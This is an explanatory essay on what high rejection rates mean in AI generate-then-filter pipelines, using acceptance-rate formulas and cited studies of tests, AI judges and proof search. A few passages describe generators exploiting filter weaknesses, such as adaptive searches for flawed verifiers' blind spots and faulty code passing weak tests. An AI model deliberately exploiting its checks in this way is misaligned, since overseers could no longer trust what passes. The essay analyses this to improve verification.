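# What a high rejection rate reveals about an AI system whose proposals are filtered

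## How a generate-then-filter pipeline works and what its rejection rate counts

Many AI systems work in two steps. A generator, which may be a model, an agent or a person, produces many proposals, such as proofs, code changes, bug reports, papers or candidate drug molecules. A filter then accepts some and rejects the rest. This arrangement has spread because language models make proposals cheap to produce, while careful judgment is still slow and expensive. The rejection rate is the share of proposals that the filter rejects. Whether a rate of 95% reflects badly on the generator depends on several other quantities.

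Code completion is a small generate-then-filter pipeline that programmers use every day. As they type, a language model proposes the next stretch of code in grey text, and they either press the tab key to accept it or keep typing. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that in JetBrains' code editors, only 31% of the completions requested from the model appear on the screen, and programmers accept 31% of those. The acceptance rate is therefore 31% if it is measured against the suggestions shown, but about 10% if it is measured against all requests.

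JetBrains also tested a small classifier that hides the language model's suggestions when the programmer would probably refuse them. In trials with roughly 60 to 150 users per group, the acceptance rate per suggestion shown rose by 33% for Python and by 47% to 48% for Java and Kotlin. The rate rose because hidden suggestions were no longer counted, not because the language model had improved. The share of code that users wrote by completion fell by 10% to 14%, but these falls were not statistically significant.

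### Kinds of filter

The strictest filter in common use is the proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by formal rules. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes it as an "oracle" verifier, meaning that a proof that passes is correct. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or, often, an AI system must first translate from ordinary language. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that Lean compiles many mistranslations without error. If the translator writes "prime" where the original had "odd", a valid proof of the altered theorem still passes.

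Unit tests run a piece of code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can reject correct code and accept faulty code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from real projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks have serious flaws. Some tests require implementation details that the task description never mentions, so they reject working code. Others barely exercise the requested feature and accept incomplete fixes. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a function was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty version that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

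When a proposal can't be checked by running it, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The answers all came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones.

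A reward model, by contrast, is a network that developers train to score each proposal. Someone must set a threshold to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions, and that threshold can exclude correct proposals. In one of Iyengar's experiments, a verifier model estimated the probability that each of a software agent's patches was correct. Submitting only the patches that scored above 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had only one attempt at each problem.

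Many pipelines end with human reviewers, whose verdicts are noisy. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an idea of how noisy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes included 47 written by humans that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so they rejected about a third of the known-good work, although the setting was somewhat artificial (old issues, no automatic checks).

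In the same study, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how harshly they judged the human ones. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure is not a guide to current models. Every such analysis has to choose whose judgment to treat as the standard. METR uses the maintainers' judgment as the standard when grading the tests, but when it sends them human patches that were already merged, it treats the maintainers as the filter and the earlier merge as the standard.

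### Judging against a standard and ranking

Each of these filters can either verify or rank proposals, a distinction Stroebl and colleagues make. Verification accepts or rejects each proposal by itself against a criterion, while ranking picks the best of several. Proof checkers verify proposals. Reward models mostly rank them, typically in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n proposals and keeps the one with the highest score.

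The difference matters a great deal for the rejection rate. A verifier can accept everything or nothing, so its rate at least responds to what comes in. Best-of-100 sampling rejects 99% by construction. If half of the hundred proposals are good, about 49 good ones go in the bin. If none is good, a bad one wins. (A conference with a fixed number of places behaves in much the same way.)

Even a perfect ranker can only pick the best proposal in its batch. The chance that at least one of N proposals is good is called coverage. If the proposals are independent and each is good with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1% and a hundred proposals, coverage is about 63%, so more than a third of batches contain no good proposal for the scorer to pick. Real scorers are also more accurate on some tasks than others. Iyengar found that picking the top candidate by Weaver, a score that combines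 many weaker verifiers, gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to one judge.

### The acceptance-rate identity

Five quantities are enough to describe a pipeline:

- The acceptance rate, a, is the share of all proposals that the filter accepts. The rejection rate is 1 − a.
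- The base rate, p, is the share of the generator's proposals that are good by the standard that matters, whatever the filter decides.
- The true-acceptance rate, t, is the share of good proposals that the filter accepts.
- The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad proposals that the filter accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are good.

Take N proposals. Of these, N·p are good, and the filter accepts a share t of them, which makes N·t·p. The other N·(1 − p) are bad, and the filter accepts a share f of those. Add the two groups and divide by N:

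a = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Only the t·p part consists of good proposals, so

precision = t·p / a

Epidemiologists have used both formulas for decades, because a medical test is also a filter. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the first from the law of total probability, where p is the true share of sick people. Their "sensitivity" is t, and their "specificity" is 1 − f. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses the term "positive predictive value" for precision. Anyone who has measured t and f can use the first formula to estimate p, but few pipelines have those measurements. One exception is *VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates synthetic training images. Its filter accepted 71.4% of audited candidates, with t at 90.8% and f at 3.2%.

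The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any batch of proposals, whether or not they are independent or equally hard to judge. But t and f are averages over the proposals this particular generator makes. A test suite that catches every crude bug and misses every subtle one has a low f with a model whose bugs are mostly crude and a high f with one whose bugs are mostly subtle.

### Three pipelines with the same rate

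Suppose three pipelines each produce 10,000 proposals and accept 500 of them. All three have a rejection rate of 95%.

| Pipeline | p | t | f | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 5% | 100% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Harsh filter | 50% | 10% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 4,500 | 100% |
| Leaky filter | 1% | 100% | about 4% | 100 | 400 | 0 | 20% |

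Most people take a 95% rejection rate to mean that 95% of the proposals were bad. With the perfect filter they are right, because it removes exactly the bad ones. The harsh filter's generator produces ten times as many good proposals, but the filter keeps only 500 of them and discards the other 4,500. Every survivor is good in both pipelines, so nobody can tell the two apart by looking only at the survivors.

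The system with the leaky filter has the worst generator and the worst output, even though its filter makes few mistakes. The filter accepts every good proposal and rejects 96% of the bad ones. But the batch contains 9,900 bad proposals, so the 4% it accepts come to about 400, four times the number of good ones. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, describes the same effect over time. As a system uses up the valid findings within its reach, new ones become rare, and if f stays fixed, bad proposals come to make up most of what the filter accepts.

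### What counts as a proposal, and as good

Papers on these pipelines seldom report the figures in that table, and even the rejection rate can be hard to determine. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 conjectures of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives the count at each stage. Aletheia's AI verifier passed 212 responses. Human mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant.

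The acceptance rate is therefore 30% at the AI verifier and just under 2% at the end. Much of the gap comes from the stricter final standard, which requires an answer to the intended question. The other 50 correct responses were valid arguments about a misread or badly worded statement, often a trivial one. For Erdős-75, the agent solved a problem of some substance exactly as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then established that the printed version was a mistake. The AI verifier's precision is 31.5% if "good" means logically correct and 6.5% if it means answering the intended question.

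The figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs either, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, some of which the agent had simply found. The 700 is also doubtful, because the database's "open" label means little more than that someone looked for a solution and did not find one. The team also had too few experts to check the answers to all 700 problems, so no one knows how many of the 488 answers that never reached a human were good.

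A larger project has the same gap. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source proof-writing system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers. The system flagged 485 outputs as promising, and the team estimates that about 214 of these solve their problem. Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,300 or so, and the team acknowledges that the screening can miss useful work. The precision is therefore roughly 44%, but t is unknown.

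Their breakdown by source also shows how comparing rates can mislead. The yield was about 9% on problems from a combinatorics workshop and about 1% on problems from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The STOC problems may well be harder, but the two yields were also counted differently. For STOC, the team counted only four results, all of which it had checked carefully and the source papers' authors had confirmed, while the workshop figure is an estimate that rests partly on AI assessments. The models and the number of rounds differed too. Each of the 3,800 attempts ran for either two or four rounds of proof-writing, so counting per round instead of per problem would lower the yield for every source.

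### What the rate alone establishes

If nothing is known about the filter, an acceptance rate of 5% is compatible with any base rate of good proposals. The proposals could all be good, with the filter wrongly rejecting 95% of them, or they could all be bad, with the filter wrongly accepting 5%.

A little knowledge of the filter changes this. Since f·(1 − p) cannot be negative, t·p cannot exceed a, and therefore

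p ≤ a / t

If the acceptance rate a is 5% and the filter is known to accept 80% of good proposals, then at most 6.25% of the proposals are good. If the filter accepts 68% of good proposals, as METR measured for its maintainers, the ceiling is about 7.4%. If it accepts only 10%, like the harsh filter, the ceiling is 50%. This equals the base rate in that example because the bound is exact when f, the rate at which the filter accepts bad proposals, is zero. A low acceptance rate therefore shows that few proposals are good if the filter is known to accept most good ones, and this conclusion doesn't require measuring f.

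The other bound concerns the filter. The identity makes a a weighted average of t and f, with weights p and 1 − p, so a must lie between them. If the filter accepts good proposals at least as often as bad ones, f is the smaller of the two, and

f ≤ a

Edwards and colleagues note that Rogan and Gladen, who proposed the estimator in 1978, reserved the word "test" for a procedure that beats chance, with t above f. Items that pass such a test are better on average than the pool they came from. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, applied similar reasoning to the swab test in its Covid-19 infection survey. In six weeks of summer 2020, 159 of 208,730 samples tested positive. Even if all 159 were false positives, the test was wrong about fewer than one uninfected person in a thousand.

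A small f does not ensure that most accepted proposals are good. The leaky filter satisfies the bound, with f at 4% and a at 5%, yet four fifths of the proposals it accepts are bad. The quality of accepted proposals depends on how f compares with p, which cannot be determined from the acceptance rate. The condition behind the bound can also fail. According to *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026), a generator that adapts to earlier verdicts can search for proposals that exploit the filter's weaknesses, so a filter that is reliable on isolated proposals may accumulate false acceptances.

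The bounds allow four readings of a high rejection rate. The first is that the generator is weak and that its few survivors also deserve some suspicion. The second is that heavy rejection is a normal part of search and doesn't count against a generator that finds good proposals. The third is that the rate mainly describes the filter, since its strictness, mistakes and limited places would produce similar rates for very different generators. The fourth is that heavy filtering favours proposals that the filter overrates, so the more a pipeline rejects, the less its survivors can be trusted.

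## The view that heavy rejection shows a weak generator and makes survivors doubtful

If a filter rejects 95% of what a system produces, most people conclude that the system is bad at its task. They may also distrust the 5% that got through, and there is a good argument for this. A filter that makes mistakes accepts a small share of the bad proposals, and when almost every proposal is bad, the bad ones it accepts can outnumber the good ones.

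The effect is easiest to see if the filter stays the same while the generator gets worse. The leaky filter from the opening section accepts every good proposal and about 4% of the bad ones:

| Good proposals (p) | Rejection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 96% |
| 10% | 86% | 73% |
| 1% | 95% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2% |

The pattern follows from the acceptance-rate identity. Solving a = t·p + f·(1 − p) for p and putting the result into the formula for precision gives

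precision = t / (t − f) × (1 − f / a)

With t and f fixed, precision falls as the acceptance rate a falls, and it reaches zero when a equals f. Anyone who has measured t and f can therefore calculate precision from the rejection rate. The estimate becomes very rough near the bottom of the table, where precision falls from 20% to 2% between the last two rows while the rejection rate rises by only one percentage point.

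### The ceiling on resampling

An obvious remedy for a weak generator is to draw more proposals. Suppose a system draws N proposals for a task and submits a random one of those that the filter accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − a)^N. When at least one passes, the submitted proposal is good with a probability equal to the precision, so

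chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

Iyengar proves this by imagining that the proposals arrive in random order. Picking at random among the accepted ones is then the same as taking the first that passes, so the formula also covers a system that resamples until something passes. Only the second factor depends on N, and it can't exceed 1, so the system's chance of success never exceeds the precision, however many proposals it draws.

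The leaky pipeline succeeds at most 20% of the time. Its success rate is 1% with one draw, 8% with ten and 19.9% with a hundred. With 500 draws, the chance that the batch contains a good proposal is over 99%, but the success rate is still 20% because, on average, 20 bad proposals pass the filter along with 5 good ones.

### Weaker models on the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues tested this argument on language models that write code, using two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. For each model, they collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, and filtered them with the few unit tests that come with each exercise. To judge whether the solutions that passed were correct, they ran much larger sets of hidden tests that other researchers had added later.

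The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong, and the relation was close to linear across several model families. For some models, even passing solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling would let them match its accuracy. Because all the models faced the same tasks and tests, this is good evidence that weak generators have doubtful survivors. However, much of the effect came from badly tested tasks. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct, and the link between a model's strength and its false passes was more pronounced on those tasks.

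The team then added a penalty for false passes. A correct submission earned one point, a false pass lost between zero and eight points, and a run in which nothing passed scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the scoring did not penalize computing. With larger penalties, a weak model could do best by making no attempts.

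The best number of attempts is small because tasks differ in difficulty. The ceiling formula alone doesn't predict this, because precision is constant on a single task, so extra attempts would either always be worth making or never be. In the team's mathematical model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones.

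With these values, a solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and 42% if it comes on the third. The generator and the tests stay the same, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. After two failures, the chance that it is hard is 97%, and only 37% of passes on hard tasks are correct.

### Answers that took many attempts

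Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, looked for the same pattern in mathematics and had human experts check the survivors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each problem up to eight times, and the filter compared only the final answer with a reference answer. The researchers then sorted problems into three groups. In the first, one of the first two answers passed and the other failed. In the second, the first two failed and the third or fourth passed. In the third, the first four failed and a later one passed.

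Three mathematics PhDs judged 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two AI judges each assessed 1,000 per group. The table gives the share of passing answers that they judged wrong.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

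With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be. The error rates from the AI judges follow the same trend but are only about a quarter to a half as high. A team that relied on such a judge to measure its filter's mistakes would badly overestimate the quality of its survivors.

All these answers had matched the reference, so most of the errors are presumably in the reasoning. The AI judges had instructions to fail lucky guesses and unjustified steps even when the final answer was right. That standard is sensible for training data, which is how Rao and colleagues wanted to use the answers. Someone who only needs the final number would accept many of the answers the judges failed.

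The paper also contains a proposition that predicts the trend. It assumes that the filter accepts every correct answer, and that it accepts wrong answers at the same rate f on every problem. The model's chance of solving a particular problem is unknown, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. Now suppose that the first pass comes on attempt N. The larger N is, the lower the model's chance on this problem probably is, and the more likely it is that the pass is one of the filter's errors. Under these assumptions the calculation comes out as

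expected share of false passes = N·f / (1 + N·f)

This percentage rises with N and approaches 100% for any f above zero. With f set to about 19.4%, to match the experts' 28% at two attempts, the formula gives 37% to 44% for three to four attempts and 49% to 61% for five to eight. The experts found 35% and 49% respectively, so the simple model fits fairly well but is a little too pessimistic.

In another experiment, Rao and colleagues damaged the filter by changing 20% of the reference answers to "0". Llama-3.1-8B matched the false reference on 4.3% of the damaged problems with two attempts per problem, and on 28.1% with sixteen. They call heavy sampling an "adversarial miner" of the filter's errors, but chance is enough to explain the rise. At the two-attempt rate, sixteen independent attempts would match a false reference about 30% of the time.

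It is less clear how much the false passes harm training. With undamaged references, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.7 across five benchmarks after training on answers from two attempts per problem, and 20.7 with sixteen attempts. Qwen3-4B's average rose over the same change, from 56.7 to 57.8.

### Weak generators or hard problems?

The experts' verdicts support the claim that survivors of heavy rejection deserve suspicion. They are much weaker evidence about the generator, because the experiment used only one, Qwen3-8B, and the three groups differ in how hard the problems were for it. A stronger model would probably have had fewer problems in the last group, but an answer it found only after four failures would be doubtful for the same reason. Giving a system harder problems will also raise its rejection rate and lower its precision, even though the model hasn't changed.

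Separating the two explanations requires comparing several generators on the same problems and one generator on problems of different difficulty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. Their filter also checked only final answers, and human annotators then checked the reasoning step by step. On harder benchmarks, a larger share of Qwen2.5-Math-72B's right answers had flawed reasoning, so difficulty matters.

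The share of flawed solutions also depends on the generator. On 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, general-purpose Llama models had a clearly higher share than Qwen's specialised mathematics models. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than the Llama model with 70 billion, so size was a poor guide. A Qwen reward model chose which answers the annotators saw, which may have favoured the Qwen generators. Drawing more samples didn't remove the flawed solutions.

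### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

The argument so far relies on f staying the same when the generator changes, but in practice f tends to be higher for stronger generators. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

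Iyengar found the same with unit tests. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing solutions that are wrong (1 − precision), which they found falls as models get stronger.

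Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's two values of f, about 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests catch the weak model's errors far more reliably, but it makes so many more errors that its passing solutions are still less reliable.

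Written as odds, the trade-off is

odds that a survivor is good = (t / f) × (p / (1 − p))

A weak generator's survivors can be as reliable as a strong one's if the filter accepts a smaller share of its wrong answers (a lower f). The reduction in f has to match the reduction in the generator's odds of being right. For the Qwen2.5-72B judge, f is 2.6 times as high for the strong model as for the weak one. If the judge accepted right answers from both models equally often, survivors from a strong generator that is right 80% of the time would be no more reliable than those from a weak one that is right 61% of the time.

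In Zhou and colleagues' test on a selection of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B before filtering, and 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. On complete sets of problems, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak model and a strong one. The weaker generator's surviving answers were usually still less accurate, but by less than its raw accuracy would suggest.

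With reward models, the problem may be only a badly placed threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would give. This adjustment can't be made with a pass-or-fail test suite, which has no threshold.

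### When the inference fails

If f is zero, the argument fails, because a filter that never accepts a bad proposal has a precision of 100% at any rejection rate. Proof checkers come close to this for the formal statements they check. The argument also fails if f is merely small compared with p. Suppose one proposal in ten thousand is good, and the filter accepts every good proposal and one in a million bad ones. It then rejects about 99.99% of proposals, yet about 99% of the survivors are good.

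An average f can also hide large differences between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on the public tests and the full tests. On most tasks the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. Someone who knew which tasks those were would have little reason to distrust the survivors on the rest.

Even when the survivors are doubtful, the rejection rate doesn't show that one generator is weaker than another unless both attempted the same tasks and faced the same filter. Harder tasks lower p and can also lower t. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges reject more correct answers on hard problems. The judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and their own solutions are more often wrong when the problem is hard.

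Even when two generators face the same tasks and the same filter, the worse one can have the lower rejection rate. Suppose one generator is right 50% of the time and the filter accepts 2% of its errors, while another is right 40% of the time and makes errors so plausible that the filter accepts 30% of them. If all correct answers pass, the filter rejects 49% of the first generator's answers and 42% of the second's.

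### More samples or a better filter

Whether a team should draw more samples, improve the filter or find a better generator depends on how close the pipeline already is to its ceiling. For the leaky pipeline, the chance of success changes as follows:

| Change | With 5 samples | With 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 19.9% |
| Twice as many samples | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Half the false-acceptance rate (f) | 4.7% | 31.7% |
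| Twice the share of good proposals (p) | 8.9% | 33.5% |

With five samples, the filter's errors hardly matter, because the usual problem is that the batch contains nothing good. By a hundred, drawing more samples barely helps. A better generator helps in both cases. Iyengar proves a general version of this result, in which the filter's false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N·f. When N·f is small, sampling works almost as well as it would if the filter accepted no bad proposals. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the related point that the generator's coverage and the verifier's errors together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

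Extra samples also add less than a generator's average accuracy suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. They actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, would raise verified success by 5 percentage points if the two models failed independently. The actual gain was only 1.6 points, because they mostly fail on the same problems.

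Adding judges, a common way to improve a filter, doesn't always work. A majority vote raises the ceiling only if it lowers the rate at which wrong answers are accepted (f) relative to the rate for correct ones (t). Iyengar compared one AI judge with a majority of nine judge calls. On GPQA, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, the vote accepted more correct answers, but it also raised the acceptance rate for wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool, so extra calls mostly repeated the same errors.

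A stricter threshold is another option, but its value depends on how many attempts the system has. The software agent described in the opening section did best with no verifier when it had one attempt, with a lenient threshold when it had two, and with a stricter threshold when it had four or more.

The ceiling also implies that a system should stop working on a task once a sample has passed, since further samples can't improve its chances on that task. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping once a sample passed saved 5% to 25% of the budget without lowering the success rate by much. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point on average.

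Many tasks have no filter that can certify an answer, so a system has to choose among its samples in some other way, such as submitting the most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that accuracy is then limited to the share of problems on which the generator's most common answer is correct. With enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, at least one answer is correct on 98% of problems, but the most common answer is correct on only about 43%.

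## The view that heavy rejection is the normal cost of search

A system that can reliably check its samples doesn't have to guess which one is right. With a proof checker, it can discard thousands of bad proofs and keep the one that works. Many people who build such systems therefore consider heavy rejection normal, just as failed attempts are normal for a mathematician looking for a proof. They judge a system by whether it finds a good proposal and how much computation that takes.

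### Coverage and the cost of a good survivor

Coverage, the chance that at least one of N independent proposals is good, is 1 − (1 − p)^N, since all N are bad with probability (1 − p)^N. Solving for N gives the number of proposals needed for a given coverage:

N = ln(1 − coverage) / ln(1 − p)

If each proposal independently has a small probability p of being good, a batch of about 3/p proposals has a 95% chance of containing at least one good one. When one proposal in a thousand is good, that means about 3,000 proposals. Such a generator fails on 99.9% of single attempts but on only 5% of batches of that size.

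The cost follows from similar counting. If a proposal costs g to generate and c to check, N proposals cost N·(g + c) and yield N·t·p good survivors, where t is the filter's true-acceptance rate. Dividing the cost by the yield gives

cost per good survivor = (g + c) / (t·p)

Suppose 0.1% of proposals are good, and each proposal costs 10 cents to generate and 1 cent to check. If the filter accepts every good proposal, each one that gets through costs $110. If it wrongly rejects half of them, the cost doubles to $220.

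The rejection rate doesn't appear in this formula, and judging generators by it can lead to the wrong choice. The table compares two invented models whose proposals go through a perfect filter.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals (p) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Rejection rate | 99.9% | 90% |
| Cost to generate one proposal | $0.01 | $2 |
| Cost per good survivor if checks are free | $10 | $20 |
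| Cost per good survivor if a check costs $0.10 | $110 | $21 |

The cheaper model is the better buy when checks are free, even though its rejection rate is far higher. At ten cents per check, the other model becomes the better buy because the cheaper one needs a hundred times as many checks.

The argument also depends on a filter that almost never accepts a bad proposal. In a batch of 3,000 with p at 0.1%, about three proposals are good. A filter that accepts just 0.1% of bad proposals lets through about three of those as well, so about half of the survivors are bad. For 95% of the survivors to be good, the filter could accept no more than about one bad proposal in 19,000. Drawing more proposals doesn't help, because an imperfect filter limits the chance of success.

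### From AlphaCode to AlphaProof Nexus

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was an early large-scale example of this approach. It wrote up to a million programs for each competitive programming problem, discarded about 99% of them because they failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest. It ranked around the middle of the human competitors. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect of plain repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts at each.

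In FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites the programs that have scored best so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best known since 1969. The coverage formula is only a rough guide to such systems, because their proposals aren't independent and p can rise as the search goes on.

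*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to open problems. In the paper's system, AlphaProof Nexus, a language model edits a draft proof in Lean. If Lean rejects the draft, the model receives the error message before it tries again, and after a failed session it adds notes on what it has learned. A rejected draft can therefore help produce the proof that passes. Mathematicians who worked with the system also found that its failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem.

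### Open problems with the failures counted

The clearest recent test is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026), a benchmark that gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August. Bloom, who runs the main website on Paul Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a Lean checker. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

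At $300 per attempt and a 97% failure rate, the expected cost of a resolution was roughly $10,000. Bloom had picked only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that this price may be modest for an important open problem, which seems right when compared with a researcher's salary. This case supports the search view about as well as any could.

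AlphaProof Nexus had a similar success rate on easier material. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had written in Lean by then, and it solved nine. Nobody had selected these statements for difficulty, and some were parts or variants of the same problem. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the nine solved statements belong to seven problems, and the system unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

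The same team had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of them. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) then gave these conjectures to newer language models with a much simpler set of tools.

| Problems | System | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős conjectures chosen for difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, up to $300 each | 2 of 68 (3%) |
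| Erdős statements available in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 (3%) |
| OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 of 492 (9%) |
| OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8, up to $50 each | 147 of 492 (30%) |
| Random subset of the OEIS conjectures | Claude Fable 5, up to $200 each | 44 of 100 (44%) |

Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the OEIS subset and none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, even with a larger budget. Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians, who have failed to solve many of Bloom's for decades. The same model's rejection rate can thus be 56% or 100%, depending on which problems it is given. On PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, *Eureka* (2026) reports coverage of at least 99% in Lean at $0.17 per problem, including every failed attempt.

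Many reported costs leave out failed attempts. Adamczewski gives an average of $10 per resolved OEIS conjecture for Claude Opus 4.8, counting only successful runs. If the 345 failed runs each used their full $50 budget, the total was about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of their Erdős solutions at a few hundred dollars each and acknowledge that this omits the search through the other problems. If the search cost $300 for each of the 353 statements, the total would be about $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure is probably higher, since the failed searches ran longer than the successful ones.

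Leaving out failures can also distort comparisons between systems. *h1* (2026) compares an automated theorem prover, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. On one problem, every attempt by h1 hit Lean's time limits, so the cost of a success was undefined. The main cost comparison therefore covers only the other five, though the paper reports success rates for all six.

### Why further attempts find less

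Because problems differ in difficulty, the easy ones are solved early and the rest of the budget goes to hard ones. On the OEIS conjectures, Adamczewski found that the share solved rises by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

This makes each further success much more expensive than the average one. If the limit is $50 and a model has solved 147 of the 492 conjectures, raising the limit by one dollar costs up to $345, one dollar for each unsolved conjecture. The increase raises the share solved by about 0.09 percentage points, or 0.42 conjectures, so the next success costs about $800, compared with an average of $127. At a limit of $200, with 44% solved, the same calculation gives about $2,600.

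Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts on their 68 conjectures with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. The model resolved three more, for a total of five. All the attempts cost over $220,000, including roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the three extra resolutions cost more than $65,000 each on average.

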